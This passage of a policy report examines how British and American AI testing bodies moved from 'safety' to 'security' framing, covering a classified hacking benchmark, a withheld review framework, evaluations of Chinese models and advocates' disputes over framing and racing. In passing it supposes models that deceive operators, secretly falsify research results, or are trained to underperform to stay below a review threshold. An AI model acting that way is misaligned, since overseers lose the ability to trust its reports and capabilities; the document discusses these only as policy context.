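Emotional dependence is harder to explain as a security issue, because a lonely person talking to a chatbot faces no criminal or foreign enemy. The institute studied it anyway, which suggests that the word "security" did not by itself end the work on bias. Kyle had excluded bias by name, but no one had excluded emotional dependence. A different minister could have renamed the institute and left discrimination in its mandate.

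The American center offers less to compare. None of the 16 items it has listed since June 2025 mentions discrimination, fraud or emotional dependence. The center does not appear to be testing unreleased models for these harms, though others in Washington may be.

### Was bias ever central?

Defenders of the narrowing can argue that little was lost. Ian Hogarth said that the British institute had always focused on security, and none of its 25 posts from the year before the renaming mentions bias or discrimination in its title or summary. Its early work was mostly on testing methods, dangerous abilities and safety cases. On the American side, NIST's page still has four updates from before the renaming, which cover AI agents, draft guidelines, a joint test with Britain and a meeting of the international network.

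The reply is more convincing about what the two bodies had published than about what they would have done next. The British institute was 15 months old when Kyle excluded bias, and a new organisation often publishes its plans long before its results. In October 2024 it had opened a programme of grants, worth up to £200,000 each, on AI's effects on society, and it announced the 20 winners in April 2025, after the renaming. A list of publications would not show research on discrimination that the institute might have started in the same period.

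In the United States, much of the work on bias was probably done outside the center. When NIST rewrote its consortium's agreement in March 2025, the new wording on bias affected universities, companies and other outside groups. Their papers would not appear among the center's updates, so counting only the center's publications could miss most of the effect.

Many other researchers still study discrimination. They can test models that the public already uses, and they may know more about employment or lending than the institute's specialists in hacking and biology. However, they usually don't have access to models before release, which the institute has but no longer uses to look for bias.

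## What did the security turn do to publication and independence?

In 2026 the American government made most of its testing of American AI models secret. Trump's June order created a classified test, officials reportedly told the center to stop issuing reports, and the White House refused to publish its rules for reviewing models before release. The center still published evaluations of Chinese models. Britain adopted security language before the United States did, but its institute kept publishing results for named American and Chinese models, so the language alone cannot explain the American secrecy.

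### A classified test for hacking ability

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed senior officials. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for reviewing models.

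Benchmarking here means giving models the same hacking tasks and comparing their scores. A model above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to use the model early. The order rules out any compulsory licence, so a developer can skip the whole process.

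The Brennan Center pointed out that nobody knows what will happen if the 30 days end while testers are still working or disagree with the developer about a fix. The company could apparently release the model anyway, at the risk of angering the administration.

The order also gives the NSA's director an important decision, but the drafting makes it unclear which one. One sentence covers the benchmarking, the threshold and the sharing of assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next assigns "such a determination" to the director. In a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), Ted Budd, the Republican senator who defended the center that month, took this as power to decide when to share assessments. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu took it as power both to set the standard and to decide which models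 meet it. The wording better supports reading it as a decision about the threshold, because the earlier sentence uses "determine" only about that. On any reading, the director must consult the national cyber director, Trump's science adviser and CISA, but need not consult the Commerce Department.

The classified tests cover much less than the center did. The center evaluated biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, whereas the order's threshold depends on hacking alone. A model that hacked poorly but often deceived its operators would fall below that threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as continuing an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security.

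Trump's order requires the three agencies to consult NIST's director but does not mention the center. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios that "CAISI's absence is hard to ignore," using the center's abbreviation at the time.

### Officials tell the center to stop publishing

The center had already lost some control over what it could announce. According to one unnamed person cited in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), officials told the center to take down its announcement of new testing agreements shortly after it went up, while the White House was still working on the order.

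On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

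The center could keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and nobody has published a written instruction. But later events fit its account. ABC News reported that members of Congress were asking in August why the reports had stopped. By November, the center had still published no new evaluation of an American model.

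Senator Budd accepted the security case but still thought the administration was withholding too much. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He agreed that the government had to secure critical infrastructure, praised the NSA's expertise, and warned that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with it. But he asked them to let the center work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He argued that outside researchers and companies use published findings to build better tests and avoid unsafe models.

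The public probably lost less from the halt than the headlines suggested. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, and the center had already left most of its evaluations unpublished. But before June, its staff and managers at NIST could argue for releasing a result, whereas afterwards they apparently needed permission from officials outside the Commerce Department.

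### A framework that only companies could read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the 1 August deadline. The White House went through it with companies on 4 August and did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Trump's order classified the benchmarking process and did not require publication of the framework, so officials could keep it private.

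In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini could not establish whether the White House kept the framework from the public for national security, to avoid outside comment, or for some other reason.

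People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents to Axios. It covers closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, that have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the government's review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

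These gaps matter most to companies that are not part of the discussions. A developer that doesn't know what "state-of-the-art" means can't tell whether to submit its model. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers feared the rules would favour closed models with a reputation for being "government-approved". It was also unclear whether any allied governments could become trusted partners, and Britain did not respond when Axios asked about it.

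Democratic senators wrote to the administration that month asking for a clear public framework, arguing that it would give industry and allies confidence in American AI (Senator Warner's office, 2026). The White House had still not released it as of 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

### Thirty records, sixty pages

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonpartisan group that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It sent requests to the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, and sued all four on 1 September.

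The group's request covered the text of the framework, the participating companies, the legal authority for the process, and GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse where AI companies help find and repair software flaws. Allen (2026) argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration had a record of playing companies off against one another and had retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. Without published rules, outsiders could not tell whether the administration was treating developers equally.

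Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that Trump's order makes only the benchmarking method secret, not the framework. It also quotes a White House official, who explained that just because documents are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". If the official was right, the White House was withholding a document it could lawfully publish.

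The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the cyber director's office declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office had found 30 records (60 pages) and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, lists the government's reasons.

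| Withheld records | Pages | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Framework dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged internal discussion |
| Draft executive order dated 24 May, cited as covering legal authority | 7 | Privileged internal discussion |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

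The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That argument is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark, because the national security exemption protects properly classified information. Agencies may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been mistaken about its status. Officials had also discussed the framework with selected companies, though sharing a document in confidence carries less risk than publishing it.

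For the draft order, the government relied on the privileges that protect presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice, and claimed no security exemption. Any administration might claim the same privileges for a draft on taxes or farming. The grounds for the business exemption for the 28 messages were also partly commercial, because officials had drawn the trusted partners from customer lists that companies had supplied in confidence.

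Those messages show that officials were already telling companies, five weeks before the date on the framework, which partners could have early access. Protect Democracy told the court that in late June OpenAI also limited a forthcoming model to partners the government had vetted. So the government had begun to influence who received new models before it finished writing the rules. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

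### Reporting to the White House

ABC News reported on 8 November that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The story followed the October report of a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House.

The center never had the independence of a court or central bank, as Burns' removal showed. But it was part of NIST, a technical agency with its own procedures for producing and checking measurements. An informal channel to the White House lets political staff see a result before NIST's managers have approved it, and may leave few records of what those staff asked the testers to do.

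Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry, though the story gives no example. The Brennan Center had raised a similar concern in June. It noted that some AI developers had donated large sums to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation, and that a federal judge had found the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic to be an unconstitutional abuse of power. A tester who reports to the White House may therefore be assessing models made by the president's donors or by a company that the administration has tried to punish.

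Others argued that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center's history somewhat supports this, since senior officials had largely ignored testing until they became personally worried about Mythos. But the public benefits less from the center's prominence if it can't publish what it finds.

### Chinese models stay public

The center kept publishing evaluations of Chinese models despite the pause. Before June, it had reported on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. It published two more evaluations of Chinese models within a week of the reported halt.

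The first concerned GLM-5.2, an open model from the company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long. In a summary dated 17 July, CAISI (2026) judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, but appeared to resist some attacks better than other open Chinese models.

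The second was a joint test with Britain of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published on 23 July. The testers gave it ten attempts at the simulated 32-step attack on a company that the British institute had used to test Mythos. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and CAISI, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

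In another test, the models had to exploit 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker chooses, but the leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 weaknesses on average. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary.

The comparison shows why it matters which results the American government publishes. American models were the best at hacking by these measures, but the center published the least about them. In the step comparison, the joint report gives only an average score for the American models, so a hospital or bank can't use it to learn which company's model is most dangerous. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. They reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but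 gave no equivalent result for American safeguards.

The selection of published results could be misleading even if each result is accurate. Someone who read only the center's evaluations would learn much about weak Chinese safeguards and little about American ones. This imbalance suits Lutnick's aim of helping American companies compete, and gives them an official list of their rivals' faults.

There is also an innocent explanation. Anyone can download an open model, so the center needs no testing agreement with the developer and owes it no confidentiality. Attackers can test the model themselves, so they learn little from a published score. This explanation fits GLM-5.2 better than Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI had planned to release by 27 July, four days after the two governments published their results. The governments evidently thought an early warning to defenders outweighed any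 help to attackers.

Even the center's evaluations of Chinese models became narrower. On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick why the center had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in those models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). The White House's Action Plan had given the center that task a year earlier.

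### The case for secrecy

Published test results can help attackers. If a criminal reads that one model completes a simulated attack far more often than another, he knows which to use. A description of how testers got round a model's safeguards is even more dangerous. If the British specialists who extracted anthrax instructions from a chatbot had published their method before the developer fixed the fault, they would have helped anyone who wanted to repeat it.

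Classifying a benchmark also makes it harder to prepare for. Developers who know the exact tasks can train a model to do well on them, or to do badly enough to stay below the threshold for review.

Developers may also share more in confidence. The Congressional Research Service notes that a company taking part in the American review may face questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of the company's own attempts to break it. Competitors and foreign spies would want this information, so Trump's order lets the framework include requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Because the process is voluntary, a developer that fears leaks can decline to take part.

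These are good reasons to hide attack methods, test questions, unreleased designs and customer lists, but much weaker reasons to hide what counts as a covered model, who decides, or how a company can appeal. Knowing which official signs off on a review doesn't help an attacker. The withheld framework appears to contain this kind of administrative information, perhaps mixed with security measures that deserve protection. Agencies often publish such documents with the sensitive parts blacked out, but the government told Protect Democracy that it could not separate any part for release.

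### The case for publication

Publication lets other people find mistakes. The GLM-5.2 evaluations are a small example. The American center and the British institute each published an assessment of the model's hacking ability, and both found it close to Opus 4.6. The British institute also found that it fell further behind on long simulated attacks, where it matched the older Opus 4.5. The two bodies work together, so this was not a fully independent check, but readers could compare the findings and see where they differed.

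Nobody outside the government can do this with the classified benchmark. Liu criticised the arrangement because the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, and nobody with the right expertise outside the process can catch its errors. She proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The extra step would take time, but it would allow outside checking without making dangerous results public.

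Published rules also give everyone a common baseline. Protect Democracy told the court that California legislators were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal framework, and that investors were making commitments under rules they could not read. A state could unknowingly duplicate federal tests, or leave a gap because it assumed the federal government had covered the subject.

The third benefit is protection from political pressure. ABC News compares AI testing with American car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. An official who wanted to hide a bad result for a favoured manufacturer would have to explain why it was missing. When tests are unpublished, a minister can ignore or exaggerate a finding, and the testers can't easily correct the record.

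In the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, the public learned what the testers thought of the company's repairs only from an unnamed official. A short technical report that left out the attack method would have let outside experts test whether Anthropic's models were worse than others.

### Britain publishes more

The British institute also keeps some methods and results secret, and one of its partners, the National Cyber Security Centre, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Even so, the institute names American models, including in its reports on Mythos and on the hacking test that went wrong. Its July post, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares two Chinese models with named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute reports there that it used 70 tasks, gave each model five attempts at each, and probably underestimated the open models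 slightly.

AISI found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the closed ones. Its earlier internal tests had put the gap at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI kept that earlier figure private until releasing it could help people understand how quickly the gap was closing. The gap is roughly how long a company has to prepare its network defences before anyone can download today's most dangerous abilities without safeguards. AISI linked the finding to the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to invest in basic defences.

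The post contains some information that attackers could use, including an estimate that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for an Anthropic model of similar ability. The institute evidently decided that defenders needed to know this too. It did not publish the tasks themselves or instructions for an attack. This is a workable compromise, and the American center took a similar approach with Chinese models.

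### Security framing or control of the results?

The timing is evidence against the idea that security framing leads directly to secrecy. Lutnick gave the center a national security mandate in June 2025 and specified that its evaluations would be unclassified. The center published under that mandate for a year. Publication stopped when officials outside the Commerce Department gained influence over testing and the NSA received its new role. But Mythos had appeared only two months before that, so officials may have wanted more secrecy because the danger had grown, regardless of who was in charge.

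Britain is better evidence because its institute also has "security" in its name, partners in the intelligence services and access to the same kinds of dangerous models, yet it publishes far more about them than American testers do. The difference is that the British institute's own technical leaders appear to decide most of what to release, while American testers have to satisfy the White House. Britain may also find openness easier because most of the companies it embarrasses are foreign.

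The withheld records support the same conclusion. The government gave several grounds for withholding them, including national security, but it did not use that ground for the draft order it cited on legal authority. Officials who wanted to avoid scrutiny could have kept that document private without any security framing.

But the security framing made secrecy easier. Once officials describe a model's abilities as a threat to the nation, they can classify test results, hand the tests to an intelligence agency and tell a court that disclosure would cause grave damage. An office that tested hiring software for bias would struggle to justify any of those steps. American officials could use the security framing to withhold results, and because they controlled the center, they could choose which ones.

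The British institute's openness has no firmer legal basis than the American center's had. The institute isn't established by statute, and no law requires it to publish its evaluations. A minister who wanted them kept private could give much the same instruction that Cairncross reportedly gave.

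## Why do AI safety advocates disagree about the framing?

Nearly all the advocates in this dispute want governments to test frontier AI and guard against loss of control. They disagree about whether it helps to talk about hackers and weapons. Some of their differences are about facts, such as how officials react to this language, while others are about honesty or which harms matter most.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
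|---|---|---|
| Will officials who worry about hackers come to worry about misalignment? | Fact | Their response to a misaligned model that is no use to criminals |
| Do officials see through a change of vocabulary? | Fact | Their own accounts of why they trusted or dismissed an adviser |
| Does talk of national advantage make governments race? | Fact | Records of what persuaded governments to speed up |
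| May advocates lead with a danger other than the one they fear most? | Honesty | No measurement |
| Is keeping a testing body open worth giving up its work on discrimination? | Priorities | No measurement, though it matters whether anyone else does the work |
| Who should decide how much risk from military AI is acceptable? | Priorities | A decision by elected bodies |

### Starting from what officials already fear

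After Trump's election in November 2024, advocates looked for aims they shared with Republicans. These included keeping advanced chips from China, protecting American models from theft, and preventing AI from helping anyone make biological weapons. Advocates expected much less from safety treaties or from rules that would slow American companies. Some hoped the Defense Department would become an ally, since it has far more money than the Commerce Department and Republicans are less inclined to cut its budget.

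Anton Leicht, who writes a newsletter on the politics of AI, opposes much of this strategy but explains its logic well. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025), he wrote that Republicans had little interest in regulating a commercial product but might well want a strategic asset to be safe and reliable.

A reader who replied to one of Leicht's essays went further and wanted advocates to describe AI itself as a potential adversary. In this reader's view, "safety" is about the harm we might do to others, "security" is about the harm others might do to us, and governments now cooperate only on security. Describing AI as a potential adversary would let the security framing cover loss of control, even when no hacker or foreign state is involved.

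Advocates also favour cyber and biological risks because they can demonstrate these risks. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that models can already help attackers mount sophisticated cyberattacks. An official can watch a model break into a simulated company, whereas loss of control was still hard to demonstrate in early 2025.

An official who has watched a hacking demonstration may conclude that hacking is the whole problem. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) argues that Anthropic's Fable 5 briefly won policymakers' attention but left them "worried about the wrong risks". Its author personally estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The author runs a think tank that tries to arrange such conversations, and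 acknowledges this conflict of interest in the essay.

The security argument has fared better in Washington than this complaint implies. In October 2026 two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, helped write the guidance on control incidents. But agents that hack are the easiest kind of misalignment to explain to a security official. Nobody has yet tried to interest the same agencies in a model that secretly gives its developers false research results.

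Safety and security work also overlap. Rescorla points out that AI systems can misbehave badly when nobody is attacking them, and that attackers can manipulate the same systems into doing what the attackers want. A team that can run an agent in a realistic simulated network can study both problems. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released parts of its evaluation software for anyone to use, and that software works the same way whether the user is worried about criminals or misaligned models.

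However, staff have to decide what to look for, as the British hacking test that went wrong showed. Security work gives an institute the means to study misalignment, but its leaders must also choose to study it. The leaders of Britain's institute chose to do this far more than those of the American center.

Finally, advocates argue that an office must stay open to benefit from a change in politics. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* advises them to make what progress they can now and to prepare proposals for when an alarming new capability or a public failure revives interest. In August 2026, Leicht's *Locked Down* cited the American center's "unlikely return from what seemed like a deathbed" as an example of how a civilian agency can recover. He thought good technical work had brought it back, which supports the case for keeping testers employed but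 is not particular evidence that security language helped.

An agency can also grow in a direction its supporters dislike. Leicht warned in 2025 that a move towards national security would be irreversible. Many people have reasons to keep the new arrangements once officials restrict information, companies depend on defence contracts and the Pentagon has a new budget line.

### Do advocates hide what they fear most?

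Nate Soares thinks many advocates are too timid. He leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iran obtain nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, in a process that might begin within three years.

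Soares argues that advocates who warn officials about a milder danger than the one they fear waste the time officials are willing to give them, and can seem evasive. When someone who expects human extinction asks only for annual reports, listeners suspect a hidden motive, such as helping established companies by burdening new ones.

Soares' main example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. By his account, it more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatened human extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. One of the drafters, a friend of his, drew the opposite lesson from the veto, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares instead noticed that Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance had criticised regulation for slowing America down or protecting big companies,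 as though AI were an ordinary industry. He concedes that the episode fitted both views.

Soares found better evidence in the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is surprising for a book with that title, since advocates often assume security officials want to hear only about weapons and China.

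The group is small, however, and the authors chose whom to ask. Praising a book is also a smaller commitment than backing a law. Most elected officials declined to comment, and when Soares wrote, no member of Congress who had praised the book privately had endorsed it publicly. His friend from SB 1047 said the endorsements had changed their sense of what Washington would tolerate, but doubted that this showed a bolder bill would have worked in 2023.

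Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, challenged Soares in the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. One thought a stricter SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and could not think of any opponent who would have switched to supporting it. The companies and investors who lobbied against the weaker version certainly wouldn't have. The same reader believed officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved, which fits the effect Mythos later had on the Trump administration.

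Soares replied that he had wanted a different kind of bill, one that was openly about extinction and designed to prevent it. He recalled expecting such a bill to be less likely to pass but to have a better effect on public debate, though he acknowledged that hindsight might have colored his memory. He and his critic were partly judging success by different standards. Someone who wants a testing budget this year will worry more about putting off a committee chair than someone trying to change what politicians discuss over ten years.

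People can be candid without predicting extinction. Another reader suggested that people find the position they can state with confidence, which might only be that there is a real threat and society should do more about it. Soares' objection applies to people who fear one thing and talk about another, so it doesn't apply to a biologist who talks about engineered viruses because they are her main fear.

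Advocates can use security language and still be open about their concern that AI may escape human control, by saying that this would threaten the country's security. Peter Kyle said something close to that in Munich when he renamed the British institute. It is harder to defend advocates who mention only criminals and foreign states while privately expecting misaligned AI to be the greater danger. They can reply that lobbyists always choose arguments to suit the listener, and that the dangers they mention are real. Whether that is enough depends on whether the official would feel misled on learning the rest, and polling officials can't settle how much that should matter.

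A campaign in Britain partly tested policy experts' warning that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction and superintelligence. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) describes how his group, ControlAI, briefed more than 150 lawmakers on both subjects in little more than a year. The campaign won the support of 112 lawmakers, and Alfour also credits it with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. He thinks persuasion is the easiest part of the work, since most of the lawmakers he met had never heard the argument.

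A critic counted the supporters and found that only 35 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The others were in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic searched for what five of the MPs had said about AI and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. Lake relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, a group that tests models. But Alfour's essay treats work on such tests as a distraction from warning politicians.

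The campaign shows that a politician can hear the word "extinction" and still sign. It doesn't show that plain speech works better than security language, because nobody gave similar lawmakers a security briefing and compared the results. It also took place under a government that was not hostile to AI safety, so it provides little evidence about how the same briefing would have gone in Washington in early 2025.

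In the discussion below his essay, Alfour made the same complaint about the British institute. He wrote that if its staff care mainly about extinction, they were wrong to publish a trends report that doesn't mention it. The report did devote a chapter to loss of control. Civil servants have good reason to report their measurements and leave out their private forecasts, but a minister who reads only the test scores may not understand why some scientists find them frightening.

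### Can advocates still pass as neutral experts?

Leicht distrusts the change of vocabulary for a different reason. On 17 February 2025, three days after Kyle renamed the British institute, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that the methods advocates used in 2023 had stopped working. Back then, politicians knew they didn't understand AI and were glad to hear from experts. Advocates could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about restraining big technology companies, because few politicians had formed a view. Leicht credits such meetings with persuading Rishi Sunak to found the British institute.

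By 2025 many politicians believed, not always correctly, that they understood AI. Republicans associated AI safety with Biden. An aide could find out in one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Leicht thought a clever new argument would usually fail because politicians would reflexively dismiss it as what the other party had wanted the year before.

Leicht imagines a former head of AI safety, now head of AI security, who asks Congress for the same limits on open models and gives the same warnings about loss of control. Someone will ask him what the difference is, and "security sounds great to Republicans" is not an answer. Leicht thinks advocates need to change their proposals before they rename them. He asks which proposals from 2023 they would give up, and doubts that adding secure data centres and export controls to the old list will be enough.

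Leicht and Soares therefore agree that officials notice thin repackaging, but Leicht wants advocates to change their agenda to fit the new name, while Soares wants them to stop repackaging and say what they fear. An advocate who believes that extinction is likely can't easily follow Leicht's advice, because they may consider the unpopular proposals essential. *AI Safety Policy Won’t Go On Like This*, a response on LessWrong, welcomed the call for reframing, but a commenter there insisted that the point was still to prevent AI from killing people, however unfashionable that sounded.

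Alfour's experience seems to contradict Leicht's claim that politicians already know about AI, but the two may have had different politicians in mind. Leicht was writing about the officials who set AI policy in the leading countries, and most of Alfour's lawmakers have little power over it. Leicht also distinguishes agreement from priority, and signing a statement shows only agreement. Voters tend to support safety rules when a pollster asks, but hardly any name AI safety among the issues they care about most, so politicians risk little by ignoring it.

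In May 2025 Leicht added that advocates could lose the support of both parties. Republicans might see the new patriotism as insincere, and Democrats might remember it when they returned to power. Leicht's *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (2025) makes an exception for groups that had long wanted a tougher policy on China, because their position was credible. It is more critical of those who called a project "America First" merely because it was in the United States. He thought they would have kept more of their standing as experts by saying nothing about politics.

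The evidence since then is mixed. The House committee's unanimous vote for the American center in June 2026 suggests that supporters of testing still had support in both parties. But Leicht's warning was mainly about proposals that are politically difficult to support, and testing was still voluntary and easy for politicians to back.

A reader who replied to Leicht saw a precedent in the American debate of the 1950s and early 1960s over banning nuclear tests, and quoted the summary of a historian's article on it. Many of the scientists who wanted a ban had moral reasons, but found that to influence policy they had to uphold the nuclear deterrent instead of questioning it. The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed them, worked to strengthen the link between nuclear weapons and national security. When Congress debated the Limited Test Ban Treaty, scientists with equally good credentials disagreed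 about whether a ban was feasible or worthwhile. Their dispute weakened the treaty as an arms control measure and damaged scientists' reputation as objective experts.

In 1963 the campaigners won a treaty that ended American, British and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but it allowed underground tests, and the arms race continued. AI safety advocates are considering a similar bargain, since the scientists won something real after accepting a premise they disliked. But once both sides agreed that the goal was a strong deterrent, Teller could answer the scientists as a weapons expert. Similarly, if an advocate says that testing AI makes America stronger, other experts can reply that testing slows America down. Still, the history can't show that an openly moral campaign would have won a better treaty, or any treaty at all.

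### Does talk of national advantage feed a race?

Scholars use "securitisation" to mean presenting something as a security issue to justify exceptional treatment. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) study the process in the United States through 25 public statements. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman (2024) illustrates it with two neighbouring countries. If one country builds a coal plant near the border and the pollution kills ten of the other's citizens a year, nobody expects the neighbour to bomb the plant. If the first country instead fires a missile that kills five, bombing the launch site becomes thinkable, even though fewer people died.

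Some advocates fear that treating AI as a security issue will push countries to develop it faster. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that a race, or even talk of one, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. A developer who thinks coming second would be a disaster has a reason to skip a month of testing, even if no rival is close behind.

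Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to show that racing to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They begin with two assumptions that people use to justify a race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous:

- A state that is about to lose would have reason to attack before its rival finishes, which could start a war between great powers.
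- Each side would have less time to learn how to control what it was building.
- The winner's new power could undermine liberal democracy at home.

Their alternative is an agreement not to build superintelligence, with ways to check that each country complies. The summary of *The Manhattan Trap* argues that inspectors could verify this because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be integrated into a country's economy.

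That last premise is weak. Leicht observed in 2025 that the most promising route to advanced AI was through useful consumer products, which companies sell to pay for the next model. If so, a dangerous project might use much the same chips, staff and data centres as an ordinary chatbot, and inspectors would struggle to tell the two apart.

Another objection, from a reader of *The Manhattan Trap*, is that a government might prefer to build superintelligence while its rival holds back, even if the citizens of both countries would be better off with mutual restraint. The paper describes a trust dilemma, in which each country likes mutual restraint best and races only because it fears that the other will. Inspections solve that problem by removing the fear. But a government that preferred to build alone would have a reason to cheat even if it trusted its rival completely, so an agreement would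 need penalties as well as inspections.

Opponents of a race also use security arguments. In AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, Katzke and Futerman recall that the atomic bomb gave America great influence, but the arms race that followed brought it close to destruction. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Katzke and Futerman were responding partly to a commission that advises Congress on China. Its top recommendation in 2024 was a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI.

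Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety advocate, took a similar approach in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. The paper used the language of national security to argue for preventing superintelligence. Under its plan, as Leicht describes it, great powers would deter one another from building destabilising systems by threatening to sabotage those systems, though this method could itself start a conflict.

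So the race objection applies more strongly to the promise of national advantage than to the word "security". Futerman draws this distinction from the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied ten cases of possible threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and damage to the ozone layer. Sears found that great powers failed to act adequately when they put their nation's survival ahead of humanity's. They did better with the ozone layer and, to some extent, biological weapons.

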